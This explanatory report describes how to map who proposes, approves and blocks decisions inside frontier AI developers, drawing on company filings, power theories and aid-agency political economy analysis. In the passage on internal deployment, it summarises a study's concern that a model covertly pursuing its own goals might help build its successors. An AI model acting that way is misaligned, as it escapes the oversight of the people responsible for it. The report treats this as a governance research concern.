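# Mapping who decides and who holds power inside frontier AI developers

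## Frontier AI developers and the decisions they take

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Perhaps a dozen companies do this, most of them in the United States and China. People inside them decide which models to build, who may use them and under what restrictions. An outsider can trace how these decisions are made with a decision map, a table of consequential decisions that shows who proposes each one, who must agree, who can block it, whose resources it depends on, and what evidence supports each entry. Some entries can be filled in from charters and stock-market filings, others rely on court records, press reports or the accounts of people who were present, and some stay blank.

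### The developers

As of December 2026 the main developers were these:

| Developer | Known for | Legal form | Listed or private |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit parent | Private |
| Anthropic | Claude | Public benefit corporation | Listed since November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini | Unit of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Alphabet is listed |
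| Meta | Meta AI | Ordinary corporation | Listed |
| xAI | Grok | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation | SpaceX listed since June 2026 |
| Microsoft AI | Copilot | Division of Microsoft, an ordinary corporation | Microsoft is listed |
| Mistral | Mistral models | French company | Private |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek models | Chinese company | Private |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Chinese technology group | Listed |
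| Zhipu | GLM | Chinese company | Listed since January 2026 |

The last column matters because a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose a good deal about itself. Before its shares began trading, Anthropic had to file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, showing who holds which votes. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, call it the first frontier lab to go public. That is true only on a narrow definition, since SpaceX, which owned xAI, went public five months earlier, and Zhipu had listed in Hong Kong before either.

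OpenAI is still private. It filed for a listing in June 2026 and hoped to complete it that year, but now aims for the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which relies on Financial Times reporting. Until it lists, outsiders know its structure mainly from its own web pages, what state officials have made public, and leaks. The parent companies of Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI file quarterly reports, but these cover enormous businesses and contain little about who inside the AI unit approves a model.

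### Terms from company law

Shareholders own a company through its shares. A share normally gives its holder a claim on the profits and a vote on a few matters, most importantly the election of directors. Directors sit on the board, which sets the company's overall direction and appoints and dismisses the officers. Officers, such as the chief executive and the chief financial officer, run the company from day to day. One person can hold all three roles. Dario Amodei, for example, owns shares in Anthropic, sits on its board and is its chief executive.

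Directors and officers owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act carefully and loyally for the company and its shareholders rather than themselves. In an ordinary American corporation, this generally means working for the shareholders' financial benefit, though courts give directors wide discretion over how to do so.

A share class is a group of shares that carry the same rights. Companies create several classes when they want to separate voting rights from financial rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes, three of which exist only to carry votes and have no claim on profits.

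A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. In its prospectus, Anthropic gives its purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors are not obliged to put the public purpose first, so nobody could predict from the legal form alone how a board would choose between a profitable release and a cautious delay.

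A nonprofit parent is an organisation without owners that controls a company. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can replace every director of OpenAI Group, the company that makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also sits on the Foundation's board.

### The decisions, in the order a model meets them

Long before a model exists, someone divides the developer's computing power among its teams. Training and running models takes vast numbers of specialised chips, and developers don't have enough for every use, so the division determines whether a safety team can run its experiments and how many customers a product team can serve. Managers can move capacity between teams fairly quickly, but the purchases behind it are much harder to undo. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure,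 with $69.8 billion due within twelve months (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026).

Outsiders rarely see how a developer divides its chips among teams and have to infer it from other moves. In late 2026 OpenAI broke up its robotics division. Sostav's *OpenAI реорганизовала подразделение робототехники и перевела сотрудников в другие отделы*, a Russian trade-press account of a Fortune story, reports that the researchers went to the core research group under Mark Chen and the hardware specialists to the applied division under Greg Brockman, the company's president. Altman had earlier called for dropping secondary projects. This is decent evidence of where people went, but outsiders can only guess whether chips went with them.

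Starting a training run ties up a large block of the developer's computing capacity for weeks or months. The run produces weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and the model may have dangerous abilities that nobody intended. The developer can stop a run at any point and lose only time and money. It can also delete the finished weights, which undoes the decision if nobody has copied them, although the staff will still know that the method worked.

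Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that the most advanced systems will first be used internally, possibly with different safeguards and wider permissions than customers would get, and that some may never be released. Their main concerns are that a model covertly pursuing its own goals might help build its successors, and that a company whose AI accelerates its own research might accumulate power without outsiders noticing. They arrive at both scenarios by reasoning, and acknowledge a significant lack of information about what companies currently do. A manager can quickly cut off staff access to a model, but the code it wrote and any successor it helped train remain in use. Companies need not announce internal deployments, so outsiders trying to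 map these decisions may not know that one was made.

Setting safeguards means choosing what the model will refuse, which users get which abilities, and how closely the company watches for misuse. Strict settings drive away paying customers and frustrate legitimate work, while lax ones help criminals. When the model runs on the developer's computers, engineers can tighten or loosen most safeguards with an update, though they cannot undo help the model has already given. When the developer has published the weights, as Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba have done with many models, users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot restore them.

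The same distinction applies to public release. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet can switch it off, though it would lose revenue and anger customers, but it can't recall weights it has published. Most of the large developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they must do before training or releasing a model that has them. People outside the company can also influence a release. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI may delay public debut until 2027, targets $1 trillion valuation* (2026). Altman reportedly told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer during a preview. The account relies on an unnamed source and a report in The Information, a technology news site,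 so it is best marked as probable on a map of who decides.

Selling to a government or a military creates other risks. The model may be used for surveillance or force, and the customer also writes the developer's regulations. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon earlier in the year over agreements on military use. Either side can end a contract, but by then the armed forces may have built the model into their work, and a developer that withdraws may face government hostility in unrelated matters.

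The last decision is whether to pause work on a model or withdraw it. A pause is the easiest of these decisions to reverse, which is one reason to ask who can lift it as well as who can impose it. A developer that pauses falls behind because its rivals keep working. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). A map of who decides should show whose confidence that promise depends on.

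### Why the decision is the unit

The same person can have a lot of power over one decision and little over another, which a simple list of powerful people or an organisation chart would not show. Altman is at the top of OpenAI's chart. According to an account carried by Business Standard, the company's advisers offered its executives a choice in June 2026 between waiting until 2027 to list at a valuation of $1 trillion and listing sooner at a lower one. Altman replied that any change to the trillion was a non-starter, which suggests he had strong influence over the listing. But the same report says he told staff that officials would vet the customers for OpenAI's newest model, which suggests he had less control over who could use it.

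Fundraising shows the limits of the organization chart more clearly. In September, OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By the start of December, Exame reports, weak demand had reduced the target to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and the round was still open. No OpenAI officer could order investors to pay more. Power is divided differently at Anthropic, where an independent trust elects most of the board but does not manage daily operations, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. How much power the trust has therefore depends on which decision is being considered.

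Starting from decisions also lets a researcher link each piece of evidence to a specific decision. For example, several reasons have been reported for OpenAI's delayed listing. In June the company said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", while its bankers were warning about volatile technology stocks (The Straits Times, *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility*, 2026). By mid-September Altman was calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). Two weeks later he tied the timing to the company's ability to make "confident safety decisions" (Marketplace, *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy*, 2026). All of these reasons may be true. In a table with a row for each decision, a researcher can enter each reason with its date and source,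 and leave open which one was decisive.

A drawback of this approach is that it treats connected decisions separately. Marketplace puts OpenAI's loss for 2025 at $39 billion. A company losing that much has to keep investors willing to fund it, and that need affects its decisions about releases, safeguards and pauses, even when no investor takes part in them. A decision map therefore needs its entry for resources as well as the names of those who propose, agree to and block each decision.

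### Who wants such a map

A regulator who wants to hold back a model must reach someone at the developer who is able to do so, and that may not be the person named in the correspondence. Regulators may also have authority over a model's internal use. Stix and colleagues examined more than twenty passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. A regulator who read the law that way would still need to find out who decides on internal use.

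Investors want to predict how a company will behave when safety and profit conflict. PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), published before Anthropic's prospectus, scored the company's "governance optionality" at 8.0 and said the score could fall between 5.5 and 8.5 after the filing, the widest range of any factor on the scorecard. The unknowns included whether Dario and Daniela Amodei would have founder control and whether the trust would keep its status. The prospectus resolved both. The trust kept its status, and a company belonging to all seven co-founders got a majority of votes on general shareholder matters, though the prospectus could not show how any of them would use those votes.

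Campaigners want to know whether people use the powers they have on paper. Not For Private Gain's *November update* records that OpenAI's nonprofit has approval rights over safety and security decisions, including the power to halt a release, and lists five indicators to watch over the following year for signs that the company takes its charitable mission seriously. Other advocacy organisations have gone to court. Moran mentions a coalition that is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. Such a claim depends on who knew what when they approved the work, and a decision map records similar information.

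An employee who believes a model is unsafe can use a map of who holds power to decide whom to tell. Raising the concern is risky, and it achieves nothing if the manager who hears it can neither stop the release nor reach anyone who can. Researchers would like to compare companies, for example to see whether public benefit corporations delay more releases than ordinary ones, or whether a board with a formal veto ever uses it. For that, they need maps of several developers in the same format, with the weak entries marked.

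## What it means to hold power in an organisation

A decision map records who can block each decision. A charter may name a board, but social scientists have disagreed since the 1950s about what it takes to have power, and a mapper needs different evidence for each of their accounts.

### Winning contested decisions

The simplest account comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who proposed in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that A has power over B if A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A policeman has power over drivers when he sends them left at a crossing where most would have gone straight on. A man who stands on a street corner ordering drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would keep right anyway.

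Dahl turned this into a number, M:

M = P(B responds | A acts) − P(B responds | A does not act)

If a student has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays, and a 99% chance once his teacher threatens to fail him, the teacher's power over that reading, M, is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.98. If the probabilities are equal, M is zero and the teacher has no power over the student in that matter. M can be negative if a request makes the act less likely, as when a father asks his son to mow the lawn and the son reliably goes swimming instead.

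For A to have power over B, A's act has to come before B's response. In practice, this order often needs checking. In one of Dahl's examples, the top officials of a corporation comply at once with every policy its president announces, but the head of the sales department had proposed each policy to the president first. The dates of drafts and memos can therefore be better evidence of who holds power than the name on the announcement.

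Dahl thought a useful statement of A's power over B should give its base (the resources A can draw on), its means (what A does with them), its scope (which of B's actions A can affect) and its amount. For example, a chief executive might draw on the staff's loyalty (base) and threaten to resign (means) to influence the board's decisions on release dates (scope). Dahl also found no valid way to combine power of different scopes into one score, which is another reason to give each decision its own row.

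In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied New Haven, Connecticut. According to Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited*, he examined decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and judged those who successfully initiated proposals to be the most influential. Different people were most influential in each area. Someone who maps an AI developer this way looks for contested decisions and records who prevailed in each.

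Votes alone are poor evidence of power. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by how much more likely the Senate was to pass a measure when they voted for it than when they voted against it. Dahl saw that a senator who guessed what the majority would do and joined it would rank at the top. He called this the problem of the chameleon. Board minutes can mislead in the same way, because a director who always sides with the likely winner will appear to win every vote. To tell leaders from followers, researchers need to know what people argued for before the vote, and Dahl doubted that many such records existed even for the Senate.

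### Keeping questions off the agenda

A study of contested decisions covers only the questions that somebody managed to raise. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made this objection in 1962 and argued that power has a second face, the ability to keep a question from coming up. Lukes sets out their argument in *Power* (first published in 1974, revised in 2005). Bachrach and Baratz used the word "nondecision" for a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. A nondecision can stop a demand before anyone voices it, or before it reaches the people who could act on it. People can have this effect unintentionally, simply by supporting the usual procedures.

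Managers at a developer could keep a model from board review if the board reviewed only "new models" and the managers decided what counted as new. The evidence to collect is draft agendas, withdrawn proposals, the rules on what must go to the board, and warnings that a manager received but did not pass on.

Critics replied that nobody can observe an event that did not happen. Bachrach and Baratz answered that a nondecision is a decision, and so leaves evidence. Their answer works for a chair who strikes an item off the agenda, but less well for habits that nobody chose. Debnam, in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), objected that the term conflated the two and drew researchers into the small details of political action. Someone mapping power in a company can avoid some of the difficulty by treating only acts like the chair's as evidence about a particular person, and recording the habits as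 features of the company's rules.

Baldwin, who had already defended Dahl in *Misinterpreting Dahl on Power* (2015), thinks Bachrach and Baratz's quarrel with Dahl was about measurement. They attacked one of six measures of influence in *Who Governs?* and never cited Dahl's 1957 article, whose definition of power is broad enough to cover agenda control. Dahl later rewrote the definition so that A's preferences could be enough to change B's behaviour. This made it easier to account for what Carl Friedrich in 1937 called the rule of anticipated reactions, by which people drop a plan because they expect someone to refuse it. The rule matters for mapping power because a veto that works this way produces no refusals. The evidence for it would be plans that managers abandoned before the board saw them, along with their reasons.

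### Shaping what people want

Lukes thought both accounts missed the most effective kind of power, which prevents conflict from arising. People who have it shape what others believe and want, so the others go along willingly. Lukes (2012) adds that this power may be hidden even from those who hold it.

Steven Lukes corrected his theory in the second edition of *Power: A Radical View*. In 1974 he had defined power as A affecting B against B's interests. He now accepted that power is a capacity, which A may never need to use, and that A can also be powerful by serving B's interests. He therefore treated domination, his original subject, as one kind of power among others.

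Evidence for this account is hard to find. If directors approve a release gladly, an outsider can't easily tell whether the managers gave them good reasons or misled them. Nelson Polsby, an ally of Dahl's, warned in 1963 that an analyst who assigns "real" interests to people can attribute every disagreement to false consciousness, so that no finding could prove the analyst wrong. Baldwin makes a related point about the steelworkers of Gary, Indiana, who put up with dangerously polluted air. Lukes treats their silence as a case of power, but he assumes that cleaner air would not have eliminated any jobs. If it would have, the workers may have been making a sensible trade.

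The anthropologist James Scott had a different reason to doubt that such power is common. He argued that dominated people usually understand their position well and hide their dissent to survive. One practical test is therefore to compare what directors and staff say in public with what they say privately or after they leave. Someone mapping power would also ask who chose the directors, who briefs them, and whether they ever hear from critics of the company. Such evidence can show that managers controlled what the directors heard, but it will seldom show that the directors would otherwise have decided differently.

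### Power as the other side of dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson began with what people need from one another. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power is a property of a relation, so that "X has power" means little until someone adds over whom. A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants something that B can give or withhold, and falls with how easily A can get it elsewhere. Emerson then set the power of each side equal to the dependence of the other:

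Power of A over B = dependence of B on A

He defined power as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. An observer sees this power only when A demands something that B does not want to give, but it exists even when A makes no such demand.

Dependence runs in both directions. A chief executive needs the board's confidence to keep the job, and the board needs someone who can run the company. If both needs are strong, each side has great power over the other even though neither seems to dominate. Emerson expected the relation to shift when the needs are unequal. The weaker side can learn to want less, find another source of what it needs, make itself more valuable to the stronger side, or join with others to cut off the stronger side's alternatives. A board that hires its own technical advisers, for example, gains a source of information besides the managers.

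In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik extended this reasoning to whole organisations, which depend on suppliers, customers and investors, and to the departments inside them. A department gains power when it can secure something the organisation badly needs. Nienhüser reviewed the research on this theory and judged it well confirmed, but the review covers organisations in general and long predates frontier AI developers.

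The evidence for this kind of power is contracts, debts, control of scarce equipment, and how hard it would be to replace each supplier or person. These don't appear in an organisation's charter, but they can outweigh what it says. For example, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive in November 2023, and he returned within days.

### Formal and real authority

Formal authority is the right to decide, given by law, charter, contract or written policy. Real authority is effective control over decisions, whoever has the formal right. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model in which a superior can have formal authority without real authority, because a superior who knows too little about a proposal usually does best to accept it.

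The model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent, who works for the principal. In this example, the principal is a board and the agent is its managers. They face several plans for a new AI model, such as releasing it now, delaying it, or releasing it to a few customers. At first neither side can tell the plans apart. One plan would give the board its highest payoff, B. One, possibly the same, would give the managers their highest private benefit, b, such as career prospects or an easier job. Doing nothing gives both sides zero. For each side, at least one plan is so bad that choosing without knowing which plan is which would be worse than doing nothing.

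Both sides then try to find out more. The board has probability E of learning what every plan would bring, and otherwise it learns nothing. The managers have probability e of learning the same. Suppose the directors are part-time, so E is 0.1, while the managers work on the model every day, so e is 0.9.

| What happens | Probability | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The board knows the payoffs and picks its favourite plan | E | 10% |
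| Only the managers know them, and the board accepts their proposal | (1 − E)e | 81% |
| Neither side knows them, and nothing is done | (1 − E)(1 − e) | 9% |

The board has formal authority in all of these cases, and the managers have real authority in four out of five.

Whether the board should mind depends on how far the two sides' interests overlap. Let α be the fraction of B that the board can expect when the managers get their favourite plan, and β the fraction of b that the managers can expect when the board gets its own. Learning is costly, and the costs, g<sub>P</sub>(E) for the board and g<sub>A</sub>(e) for the managers, climb steeply towards certainty. The payoffs are then:

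Board: EB + (1 − E)eαB − g<sub>P</sub>(E)

Managers: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g<sub>A</sub>(e)

If α is 0.7, the board in the example can expect 0.1B + 0.81 × 0.7B, or about 0.67B, before subtracting the cost of its own effort. If α is 0.2, it can expect only 0.26B, even though the managers get their way just as often.

Each side puts in effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings:

Board: (1 − αe)B = g<sub>P</sub>′(E)

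Managers: (1 − E)b = g<sub>A</sub>′(e)

The board examines proposals more closely when more is at stake, when its interests overlap less with the managers', and when the managers know less. The managers then do less work, because they expect the board to overrule them more often. A board that wants well-prepared proposals therefore has a reason to examine them less closely, but doing so reduces its control.

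If the board transfers its right to decide to the managers, the managers choose whenever they know the payoffs and take the board's suggestion when only the board knows them. If nobody's effort changes, the managers choose in 90% of cases and the board in 1%. The transfer changes who chooses in only 9% of cases, those in which both sides know the payoffs. In the model, the managers would also work harder after the transfer and the board less hard, but a formal right still gets most of its value from the superior being well informed.

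If this account is right, mapping who holds power means finding out what the directors know and when they learn it. Subordinates gain real authority when their superior oversees too many things or has to decide in a hurry. Aghion and Tirole remark that outside directors who become involved only when the documents arrive usually have to approve them. Managers may also prefer an ignorant board, because a subordinate whose interests overlap little with the superior's does better to withhold information that would help the superior investigate. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by looking at who benefits from decisions, who gets courted inside the organisation, and how often superiors overrule proposals, allowing for proposals that subordinates never made because they expected a refusal.

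The result depends mainly on the board and the managers having partly shared interests. An uninformed board approves the managers' favourite plan because α is above zero, so it expects to gain something from the plan. If the plan would hurt the board on average, an uninformed board would do better to refuse, and the 81% in the example would become decisions to do nothing. Aghion and Tirole also describe a middle case, in which one of the plans would hurt the board and the managers can prove which one. The board can then withhold its approval until the managers rule that plan out. A safety framework that requires test results before a release could give a board the same leverage, if someone can check the results.

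Some other assumptions fit AI developers badly. The model contains only two parties, so a release that suits both the board and the managers but harms the public counts as perfect agreement. Neither party in the model loses anything by doing nothing, whereas a developer that holds back an AI model may lose ground to its rivals. The board's refusal also always takes effect in the model, but Emerson's account suggests that managers whom the board cannot replace may be able to carry on regardless.

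### Procedures detached from the work

Aghion and Tirole at least assume that proposals pass through the board. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan questioned how much formal structures have to do with daily work. They argued that organisations adopt offices, committees and procedures because the outside world expects a proper organisation to have them. These bring legitimacy, and with it money and support, whether or not they improve the work. Following them exactly would often interfere with the work, so organisations let practice differ from the written structure and avoid checking too closely how much it differs.

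A published procedure is therefore weak evidence of how people in a company make decisions. Anyone mapping power there would want to know when the company adopted the procedure, who was pressing for it at the time, whether anyone checks that staff follow it, and what staff did on the last few ordinary releases.

### A veto that nobody uses

A hypothetical developer's charter gives its part-time board the right to block any release. In four years, the managers have proposed twenty releases and the board has approved them all. The accounts of power disagree about whether this board is powerful.

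| Account | Is the board powerful? |
|---|---|
| Dahl, counting contested decisions | Nothing shows that it is, because there was no contest for it to win |
| Bachrach and Baratz | No, if managers label risky releases as updates to keep them from the board |
| Lukes | No, if the managers formed the directors' opinions; yes, if the board has taught the managers to want what it wants |
| Emerson | Yes, if the managers need the board and could not easily replace what it gives them, even if it never objects |
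| Aghion and Tirole | It has full formal authority, and little real authority unless it is well informed |
| Meyer and Rowan | Probably not; the veto reassures outsiders |

Dahl's definition leaves the question of the board's power more open than his counting does. Under the definition, that power, M, is the chance that the managers hold back a release when the board objects, minus the chance that they hold it back when the board does not. Judging by the record, the second chance is near zero, but nobody has ever seen the board object, so the first is unknown. The twenty approvals are consistent with an M close to 1, if an objection would always stop a release, and with an M of about 0.2, if the managers could get round an objection four times out of five.

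Aghion and Tirole's model allows a rough calculation of what a board's unbroken record of approvals shows. In the model's simplest version, only two plans are worth considering, and the board overrules its managers when it is informed and prefers the other plan. Suppose the board is informed about 10% of proposals and would disagree with 30% of those. It then overrules 3% of all proposals and has about a 54% chance of approving twenty in a row. If it were informed about half, that chance would fall to 4%. If it were informed about half but disagreed with only 2% of those, the chance would be 82%. Twenty approvals in a row therefore make it unlikely that the board is both well informed and often in disagreement with its managers. But the same record could come from an uninformed board, from an informed board that mostly agrees, or from managers who drop the plans they expect it to refuse.

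A well-informed board might sometimes disagree and keep quiet. Aghion and Tirole describe superiors who deliberately stay out of minor matters so that subordinates keep taking the initiative, but step in when something important is at stake. They distinguish this from rubber-stamping because such a superior knows enough to overrule and chooses not to, though the minutes would look the same in either case.

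Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, a preprint about control over frontier AI, take a stricter view. They call the power to stop something "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it. That is a sensible rule for what a company may advertise, but it would also dismiss a veto that works because everyone expects the board to use it. They also propose counting the decisions that changed after someone challenged them, which is a more helpful measure here.

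Suppose the invented company's papers show that the directors' questions led the managers to delay four of the twenty releases. The board then had power over those four on Dahl's definition, although the minutes record only approvals. Suppose instead that the directors received their papers the night before each meeting, and that no plan changed afterwards. A mapper should still list the board among those who can block a release, since the charter gives it that right, but should note that nobody has tested the right.

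## Political economy analysis and how it can be adapted to a company

Aid agencies developed political economy analysis to find out who makes decisions in countries where the written rules explain little. It explains decisions by the interests, resources, rules and relationships of those involved. The agencies designed it for governments, but a researcher can use much of it to study a company.

### Where the method came from

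Aid agencies used to treat poor public services mainly as technical problems. If villages lacked clean water, the agencies paid for wells and trained engineers. When a well-designed programme failed anyway, reports often gave a "lack of political will" as the reason. ODI, a British development think tank, calls this phrase a black box because it doesn't explain who was unwilling or why.

The UK's Department for International Development (DFID), since merged into the Foreign Office, used an approach called Drivers of Change to study how reforms that help poor people come about and last, or what blocks them. DFID's *Political Economy Analysis How To Note* (2009) reports that the approach was launched in 2003 and that studies followed in more than 25 countries over the next six years. Researchers sorted their answers into structures, institutions and agents. Structures are conditions that change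 slowly or lie outside a country's control, such as its natural resources. Institutions are rules, including both laws and the informal rules people follow in practice. Agents are the people and organisations that act, from ministers and trade unions to foreign governments.

Other agencies built their own versions. Sida, the Swedish aid agency, focused its power analysis on the links between human rights, democracy and poverty, while the World Bank concentrated on formal public institutions, according to IDS's *Power and Drivers of Change Analyses*. The Bank's later approach, set out in *Problem-Driven Governance and Political Economy Analysis* (Fritz, Kaiser and Levy, 2009), starts from a particular failure, such as an electricity reform that keeps stalling, instead of an overview of the country. The work has three layers, in which the researcher defines the problem, maps the organisations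 and rules around it, then asks why nobody has fixed it. *Problem-Driven Governance* separates the second and third layers because many earlier studies listed weak institutions without explaining why they stayed weak.

DFID's 2004 study of Malawi's budget shows what the method can find. On paper, the budget process determined how the government spent its money. The researchers called it "a theatre that masks real distribution and spending" because informal practices dominated it. Someone mapping power from the budget rules alone could easily have named the wrong people.

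### The steps of an analysis

*Understanding political economy analysis and thinking and working politically* (Whaites, Piron and colleagues, 2023), a guide published by the British government, warns against starting a study with a question that assumes its own answer. Asking why there is "no political will" to improve business regulations assumes that leaders are unwilling, while asking what the main barriers are leaves room for other explanations. For example, several organisations might all gain from a reform but each be waiting for another to take the risk of pushing for it, which looks like deliberate obstruction from outside.

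Next, the researcher separates slow-moving structures from rules and from the interests of the people involved. Whaites and colleagues describe a country where traders sold ordinary grain as certified seed. The profits explained why traders cheated, but not why nobody could stop them. A coalition of seed companies and government bodies commissioned a study that compared how certification was meant to work with how it worked day to day. The study showed why some people had strong reasons to block change. One remedy was a scratch card in each packet, which let farmers check the seed by phone without relying on the traders.

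USAID, the American aid agency until 2025, added a heading for recent events, which *Thinking and Working Politically Through Applied Political Economy Analysis* (Rocha Menocal, Cassidy and colleagues, 2018) calls "the here and now". Events such as a scandal or a change of leader can suddenly make a blocked reform possible. The researcher then looks at how the factors under the different headings affect one another.

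The researcher reads the laws, budgets and earlier studies before interviewing anyone. Fritz and colleagues suggest starting with a few well-informed people, asking them whom to see next, and leaving the key figures until the researcher knows what to ask them. The researcher tries to establish what each person or group with a stake in the matter wants, how much change they would accept, how much they care, and how much leverage they have over others. This involves asking several people the same questions and checking their answers against harder evidence, such as where the money went. Whaites and colleagues also recommend talking to someone the researcher usually disagrees with.

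The answers identify who could block a change and who might support it. How much someone cares about it may not match how much leverage they have. In another of the British cases, vetoes kept blocking economic reforms, and the aid team could not tell where in the process the problem lay. A local think tank mapped the people involved and their positions, and found a powerful figure outside the ministries.

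The researcher then tests the explanation, and Fritz and colleagues recommend doing so by comparing cases. Suppose a study blames a stalled reform on weak demand from citizens. If another sector in the same country reformed despite equally weak demand, something else probably stalled the reform. Similarly, a researcher who credits an AI developer's board with delaying a release should check whether developers without such a board also delayed releases.

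Under USAID's schedule, a first study takes about 14 to 20 weeks, with two weeks of fieldwork in the middle. Rocha Menocal and colleagues treat the result as a snapshot that staff should keep updating. They also want teams to record differing interpretations of the evidence, since these may show where to look next.

### Drawing influence with Net-Map

Net-Map is an interview technique that turns an informant's view of influence into a drawing. Eva Schiffer and Jennifer Hauck described it in the journal *Field Methods* in 2010. The interviewer begins with a question, such as who influenced the timing of a release. The informant writes the name of each person or organisation on a card, lays the cards on a large sheet of paper and draws arrows between them. Each kind of link, such as money, advice or formal command, has its own colour of arrow.

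Next, the informant stacks counters beside each card, with a taller stack for more influence over the question. The interviewer asks about the reasons for each stack, and about any that don't fit the arrows. If the head of product has a tall stack but no arrows of command, the influence must have another source, perhaps control of the launch calendar or a friendship with the chief executive.

Each map records what one informant believes. Ten counters on one person's map may not mean the same as ten on another's, so it is safer to compare the order of the stacks than their heights. The interviewer can use differences between maps to choose follow-up questions.

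Software can draw networks without informants. Whaites and colleagues describe a British embassy that analysed more than 11,000 news articles to map nearly 500 politicians and other influential people. The map showed unexpectedly strong connections and helped the embassy revise its list of people to meet. But this technique only picks up people who appear in the news. At an AI developer, it would probably exaggerate the importance of anyone who often speaks to the press and miss a manager who decides which teams get chips.

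### Whether the analyses changed programmes

DFID's note includes several cases in which staff acted on an analysis. In 2005 DFID was planning to work with the government of Bangladesh on safe drinking water and arsenic, but it dropped the plan after an analysis of the incentives involved found much higher risks than expected. The analysts suggested working with water users instead, to help them press the responsible agencies to do better. In Uganda, researchers found that patronage networks opposed reform of the roads sector. DFID concluded that a large package of money and technical help would probably achieve little, and began designing a programme to change incentives.

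These are the department's own accounts of its successes, with no comparison group. They show that analyses changed what staff did, but not that the new programmes worked better than the old ones would have.

Reviewers also looked at how DFID's country offices had used Drivers of Change studies. According to DFID, the reviewers found better political analysis in country plans, more awareness of risk and better discussions with local partners. DFID acknowledged that the studies varied in method and quality, and that some early ones did not turn their findings into practical recommendations. ODI was more critical, reporting that few of the studies had led to changes in programme design. Both assessments may be right, since an office can write a better plan without changing its programmes much.

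Sue Unsworth, a former chief governance adviser at DFID who had helped introduce the method, later cautioned that agencies under-used it. According to Whaites and colleagues, she blamed this partly on internal procedures that favoured technical solutions. DFID adds that a study is of little use if it arrives after the main decisions, and that follow-up often lapsed once the consultants left. The World Bank's record is hard to judge from *Problem-Driven Political Economy Analysis* (Fritz, Levy and Ort), because its eight cases are presented as examples of good practice and cannot show how often the method fails.

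These assessments are mostly about whether agencies used the analyses. They provide little evidence about whether the analysts correctly identified who held power, which is a larger gap for someone mapping a company.

### From a country to a company

No published study appears to have applied political economy analysis to a frontier AI developer, so any adaptation is untested. Whaites and colleagues do allow for studies of a single organisation, and many elements of the analysis have a rough counterpart in a company.

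| In a country | In an AI developer | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution, government and parliament | Charter, officers and board | A real state stands above the company and can enforce rules on it |
| Elections | Shareholders' votes for directors | Votes usually follow shares, and one holder may have a majority |
| Patronage | Promotion, pay, shares and access to chips | Managers usually have the right to hand these out |
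| Donors | Investors and suppliers of computing power | They expect a profit, and investors own part of the company |
| Citizens | Staff, customers and others whom the models affect | Most have no vote, and only staff and customers can leave |
| Geography and natural resources | The cost of training, the supply of chips and the number of rivals | These can change within a year |

Patronage needs the most care when applied to a company. When a minister gives government jobs to supporters, he often breaks an official rule, and the breach is evidence of informal power. But a chief executive who promotes allies or gives their teams more chips usually breaks no rule. Asking what each person would lose by objecting is therefore more useful than looking for broken rules. For example, an employee waiting to receive a large block of shares may have good reason to keep quiet.

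Companies have no real counterpart to an organised political opposition. In many countries, rival parties gain from exposing the government's mistakes, and parliaments publish their debates, which Fritz and colleagues list as a useful source. In a company, nobody has the job of publicising managers' mistakes, and board minutes are normally private. Disagreements tend to become public through resignations, lawsuits and leaks, so outsiders learn most about the decisions that caused the worst quarrels.

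The public also has less power over a developer than citizens have over a democratic government. People who neither work for a developer nor buy from it may be harmed by its models, but they cannot vote out its directors. They have to act through courts, the press or their own governments. A map should name whichever of these could affect a particular decision, because "the public" is too vague to be useful.

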